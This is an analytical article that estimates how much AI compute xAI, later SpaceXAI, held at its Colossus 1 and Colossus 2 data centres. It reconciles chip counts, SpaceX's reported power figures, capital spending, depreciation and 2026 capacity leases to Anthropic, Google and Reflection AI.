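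That $463 million includes spending by X, the social media company. Musk controlled X, xAI and SpaceX, so SpaceX treats the mergers as deals under common control and has restated its accounts as if the three had always been one group. This affects how to label chips that passed between them. If X gave xAI some of the H100s that Musk had redirected from Tesla, xAI acquired those chips, but the restated accounts would treat them as moving within the group.

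Under the same rule, SpaceX's takeover of xAI in February 2026 doesn't count as new compute. The prospectus lists $12.7 billion of AI capex for 2025, before SpaceX owned xAI. A reader who didn't know this could count the same chips twice, in 2025 when xAI bought them and in 2026 when SpaceX acquired them through the merger.

### Adding up the announcements

Colossus 1 had 100,000 chips, then 200,000, then 230,000. Each number is a total for the site, so their sum, 530,000, is 2.3 times the true count. Colossus 2 had 110,000 chips and then 220,000. Adding all five totals would give 860,000 chips, but the two sites held 450,000.

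Colossus 1 had additions of 100,000, 100,000 and 30,000 chips, and Colossus 2 had two additions of 110,000. These figures don't show whether any of the chips at Colossus 2 came from Colossus 1.

### Whether Colossus 2 took chips from Colossus 1

The first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 were GB200s, so none of them can be from the 200,000 Hoppers at Colossus 1. Only the 30,000 Blackwells at Colossus 1 could have moved. Even if all of them did, the company acquired at least 80,000 more Blackwells to reach 110,000, which gives a lower bound by chip type of about 202,000 H100e.

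Epoch AI, citing SpaceX's prospectus, lists the second batch as 110,000 GB300s, a later Blackwell model. Colossus 1 isn't known to have had any GB300s, so all 110,000 should be new. Across the two batches, at least 190,000 of the 220,000 chips should therefore be new.

Descriptions of Colossus 1 from May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent it, narrow the range further. Wccftech's *SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 over its mish-mash of GPUs* reports over 220,000 GPUs there, including H100s, H200s and around 30,000 GB200s. The site had received only 200,000 Hoppers, so at least 20,000 of the GPUs must have been Blackwells. At most 10,000 of the site's 30,000 Blackwells could therefore have left, which raises the minimum number of new chips in Colossus 2's first batch from 80,000 to 100,000. If all 30,000 were still at Colossus 1, the whole first batch was new.

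The May figures may repeat xAI's earlier statements about the site, so a fresh count would be much better evidence that the GB200s were still there.

SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, reportedly moved its training work to Colossus 2. A developer can do this without moving any servers, by copying its software and data to the other site and starting the next run there. Colossus 1 still had a full set of chips to rent to Anthropic, which makes a large physical move unlikely.

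Wccftech's headline cites the older site's "mish-mash" of GPUs as a reason for renting it out. A large training run usually has to keep all its chips in step, so slower chips can hold back faster ones. Mixed chips are less of a problem for inference, because each copy of a finished model can run on one type of chip. The mixture could explain why SpaceXAI moved its work but not the hardware.

### One power figure for the whole company

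Epoch AI's estimate that xAI owned about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025 comes from the same site data as the chip counts at the two sites, so it can't confirm them. Colossus 1's 276,000 H100e and the 278,000 in Colossus 2's first batch add up to 554,000.

SpaceX's own power figure is a better check. The company multiplies the number of GPUs installed in its data centres by the power each one draws, leaving out cooling and other building loads. It calls the result "Nameplate Compute Draw", which is close to IT power. The figure stays the same when SpaceX moves a GPU from Colossus 1 to Colossus 2 or rents it to another developer.

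SiliconANGLE (2026) gives the figure as 0.4 GW in June 2025 and 1.4 GW in June 2026. Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* gives 0.6 GW for September 2025 and 1.7 GW for September 2026, and the prospectus gives 1.0 GW for March 2026. These figures can be compared with the power implied by Epoch AI's chip counts, at 1,453 watts per Hopper, 2,090 per GB200 and about 2,216 per GB300.

| Date | SpaceX's figure | Calculated from chip counts | Chips assumed |
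| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 June 2025 | 0.4 GW | 0.35 GW | Colossus 1 complete |
| 30 September 2025 | 0.6 GW | 0.58 GW | The same, plus 110,000 GB200s |
| 31 March 2026 | 1.0 GW | 0.83 GW | The same, plus 110,000 GB300s |
| 30 June 2026 | 1.4 GW | 1.32 GW | Colossus 1, plus 444,000 Blackwells at Colossus 2 |

(The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate that SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026. That would require about 444,000 Blackwells at Colossus 2, and the calculation assumes that all but the first 110,000 were GB300s.)

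The first two rows fit well. SpaceX's figure of 0.4 GW also suggests that the Blackwells were in place by the end of June 2025, because Colossus 1 would have drawn only 0.29 GW without them.

The September 2025 row is also weak evidence against the possible move. If Colossus 2 had opened with 30,000 GB200s from Colossus 1, SpaceX would have had 110,000 Blackwells in total, drawing 0.52 GW, which rounds to 0.5. SpaceX reported 0.6, which is consistent with all 110,000 being new. The evidence is weak because a power draw 6% higher than Epoch AI assumes would also bring the figure with moved chips up to 0.6.

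The March 2026 figures fit less well. SpaceX reported about 170 MW more than the chip counts imply, enough for roughly 77,000 GB300s. This is most likely because SpaceX counts a GPU once it is installed, while Epoch AI counts it once it is running. SpaceX may have been installing chips in the next hall before switching them on.

Wccftech gave a larger count, writing apparently shortly before July 2026 that Colossus 2 already had over 550,000 GPUs. The company-wide figure also casts doubt on this count, because that many GPUs, together with Colossus 1, would draw about 1.56 GW, more than SpaceX reported at the end of June. The count may include GPUs that SpaceX had ordered but not yet installed.

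Between June 2025 and September 2026, SpaceX's figure rose from 0.4 to 1.7 GW, at least a 3.7-fold increase even allowing for rounding. Moving chips between the two sites could not have caused this increase. SpaceX must have bought chips, leased them or installed ones it had in storage, and a company with 0.4 GW of working chips is unlikely to have had three times as much in storage.

The measure has two weaknesses. It is in watts, so replacing each of SpaceX's Hoppers with a Blackwell would raise it without increasing the number of chips. It also doesn't separate purchased chips from leased ones, and SpaceX writes that it may "own or lease" its processors.

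### The dispute over one gigawatt

In January 2026, observers disputed a claim that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. Tom's Hardware ran a headline describing the site as "nowhere near" that capacity. Using a satellite-based model, Epoch AI estimated that the site still had only its first 110,000 GPUs that month, which would draw about 230 MW.

Epoch AI gave a one-in-three chance that part of the second batch had started by the end of December. But even with the whole batch running, the site's chips would have drawn only about 470 MW.

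SpaceX's later disclosure is strong evidence against the claim, if the claim referred to working chips at one site. The company reported 1.0 GW on 31 March for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 combined. Colossus 1 accounts for about 0.35 GW of that, which leaves roughly 0.65 GW for Colossus 2 more than two months after the dispute. This estimate supports Epoch AI's conclusion without relying on satellite images or assumptions about cooling.

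The claim may have included cooling and other building loads. With the multiplier of 1.4 that Epoch AI applies to most companies, 0.65 GW of chips would need about 0.9 GW in total, which is close to a gigawatt in March. But in January, the first 110,000 chips would have needed only about 0.32 GW on that basis. The gigawatt could also have been the site's planned size or the power supply available to it. SpaceX mentions "additional power capacity" beyond what its chips use, but doesn't say how much.

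In its prospectus, SpaceX claims to be the first company with a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", but the only gigawatt it reports is the combined total for two sites. Under Epoch AI's rule that a cluster must be on one campus, neither site had reached a gigawatt.

SpaceX hasn't reported a power figure for the end of 2025. That figure would narrow the dispute considerably, because it would show how much of the increase from 0.6 to 1.0 GW came before January.

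### Spending and depreciation

If the chips were new, SpaceX's accounts should include enough capital spending to cover their cost. SpaceX reports capex for its AI business separately, which makes comparing spending with chip costs cleaner than it is for Meta or Google.

| Year | AI capex | Chips added at the Colossus sites | Cost at Epoch AI's prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $5.6 billion | About 167,000 Hoppers | $4.2–5.3 billion |
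| 2025 | $12.7 billion | About 33,000 Hoppers and 140,000 Blackwells | $5.3–6.9 billion |

The spending was large enough to cover the chips in both years. In 2024 that left only $0.3–1.4 billion for buildings, networking and everything else, so xAI may have paid for some of the hardware later or leased it. In 2025 it left $5.8–7.4 billion, part of which could have paid for GB300s that came online the next spring.

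Capex could undercount new chips if some are leased. SpaceX attributes part of its higher interest costs in 2025 to "other financing arrangements for GPUs", but doesn't explain there who holds legal title to those chips. This comparison still counts them in SpaceX's stock if SpaceX controls them.

Depreciation also points to a growing fleet, but the annual figure can overstate the growth. Epoch AI, citing the prospectus, reports that GPU depreciation rose by $1.673 billion in 2025. Part of that increase would have happened without any purchases, because the first 100,000 Hoppers were in service for about four months of 2024 and all twelve months of 2025, so their annual depreciation would have tripled.

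The first quarter of 2026 is a better test because Colossus 1's Hoppers were already running for at least part of the same quarter in 2025. SpaceX reports that GPU depreciation was $908 million higher than in that quarter. Most of the increase should come from chips that came into use between the two quarters.

The increase in depreciation looks too large for the known chips. At $50,000 each, including the rest of the rack, the 250,000 Blackwells at the two sites would have cost $12.5 billion. Even if all of them had started work since early 2025, spreading that cost over six years, the period Epoch AI uses in a rough calculation for Colossus, would add only about $520 million a quarter. SpaceX may write its chips off faster, or it may have had more hardware in service than the timeline shows. Either way, moving old chips to a new building wouldn't have raised depreciation by that much.

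### Three tenants

In May 2026, SpaceX began renting its chips to other developers. The rented chips remain in SpaceX's stock, but SpaceXAI can no longer use them.

Anthropic took all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. According to a prospectus passage quoted in *SpaceX S-1*, an online discussion started by cachecow, the agreements run through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while Anthropic's capacity grew. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October for 110,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI presumes are Blackwells. Reflection AI, a startup that develops models, pays $150 million a month for GB300s at Colossus 2.

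SpaceX's revenue suggests that the first handover took place. SiliconANGLE reports that cloud agreements signed in the second quarter brought in $1.6 billion that quarter. Two months at Anthropic's full fee would have brought in $2.5 billion, so $1.6 billion is about what one would expect from a reduced fee.

The third quarter is harder to interpret. At full price, Anthropic and Reflection would have paid about $4.2 billion together. Gulf News reports that revenue from AI solutions and infrastructure rose $6.7 billion from a year earlier. Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) attributes most of SpaceX's AI income to renting out data-centre capacity. The remaining $2.5 billion of the increase could include more rentals, but SpaceX had also sold more Grok subscriptions and bought Cursor, which makes a coding tool.

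It is unclear how long the chips will stay with these tenants. At the full fee, Anthropic alone would pay about $45 billion by May 2029, but SiliconANGLE puts all the cloud agreements signed in the second quarter at $14.1 billion of contracted sales. The smaller figure may count only payments the customers can't cancel. If so, much of the capacity could return to SpaceXAI well before 2029, which would increase its compute sharply without SpaceX buying any new chips.

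Colossus 1 is the clearest reassignment of the three, since xAI had used its chips for more than a year. Google's chips may not have been reassigned. SpaceX's installed power rose by about 0.3 GW between June and September 2026, more than the 0.24 GW that 110,000 GB300s would need. SpaceX could have bought chips for Google and installed them just in time, without taking any from SpaceXAI. But it could also have given Google older chips and kept the new ones.

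### What was left for SpaceXAI

Before the leases, SpaceXAI presumably used all the compute at the Colossus sites and some rented capacity elsewhere. Epoch AI has published two estimates of SpaceXAI's compute at the end of 2025, 615,000 and 635,000 H100e. The difference doesn't mean that the company gained 20,000 H100e.

The lower estimate adds the 554,000 H100e known to be at the Colossus sites to a median estimate of 61,000 elsewhere. The higher estimate is the median of a simulation that also allows for part of Colossus 2's second batch having started early. That possibility can only add compute, so it raises the median. Plotting the two estimates as successive readings would show growth that didn't happen.

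The 61,000 figure is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI inferred from changes in xAI's infrastructure and cloud costs that it was spending perhaps $1–2 billion a year on rented computing, which would pay for 57,000–114,000 H100e at $2 an hour each. It settled on a range of 30,000–120,000, partly because the costs also include things like networking and buildings.

By mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e, 2.5 times the end-2025 total for the two sites. Epoch AI subtracts Colossus 1 and estimates that about 1.1 million were available to SpaceXAI. That estimate is probably somewhat high, because Anthropic also rents part of Colossus 2.

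Google pays about $3,300 a month for each H100e, which gives a rough idea of how large that part is. At the same rate, Anthropic's $1.25 billion would pay for about 378,000 H100e, which is Colossus 1 plus roughly 100,000 at Colossus 2. Reflection's $150 million would pay for about 45,000.

The extra 0.3 GW in the third-quarter figures would run about 135,000 GB300s, or 340,000 H100e. Because the figures are rounded, the total could be anywhere from 230,000 to 460,000 H100e.

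| H100e | Mid-2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX's stock | 1,400,000 | About 1,740,000 |
| Rented to Anthropic | −380,000 | −380,000 |
| Rented to Reflection | None yet | −45,000 |
| Rented to Google | None yet | −280,000 |
| Left for SpaceXAI | About 1,020,000 | About 1,035,000 |

On these numbers, SpaceX's stock of chips grew by nearly a quarter, while the amount SpaceXAI had barely changed. Someone who tracked only the laboratory would miss the new chips, and someone who tracked only the owner would greatly overestimate what SpaceXAI had to work with.

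The estimate is sensitive to the price of older chips. If Anthropic pays half as much per H100e at Colossus 1 as Google pays for its GPUs, its fee would cover about 240,000 H100e at Colossus 2 instead of 100,000. SpaceXAI would then have had around 900,000 H100e left in October.

SpaceX seems to be paying for more capacity than it has installed. Gulf News reports capex of $19.6 billion in the third quarter, "largely" for computing infrastructure. The 135,000 GB300s would have cost about $5–7 billion. Some of the rest presumably went to buildings, power plants and rockets, but some may have gone to chips that SpaceX has yet to switch on. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 alone to reach about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027.

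Epoch AI's future figures for SpaceXAI will probably also include the compute of Cursor's team, which now develops models with SpaceXAI's team. If Cursor brings its own rented chips, SpaceXAI's total will rise when Epoch AI's definition of SpaceXAI widens to include them.
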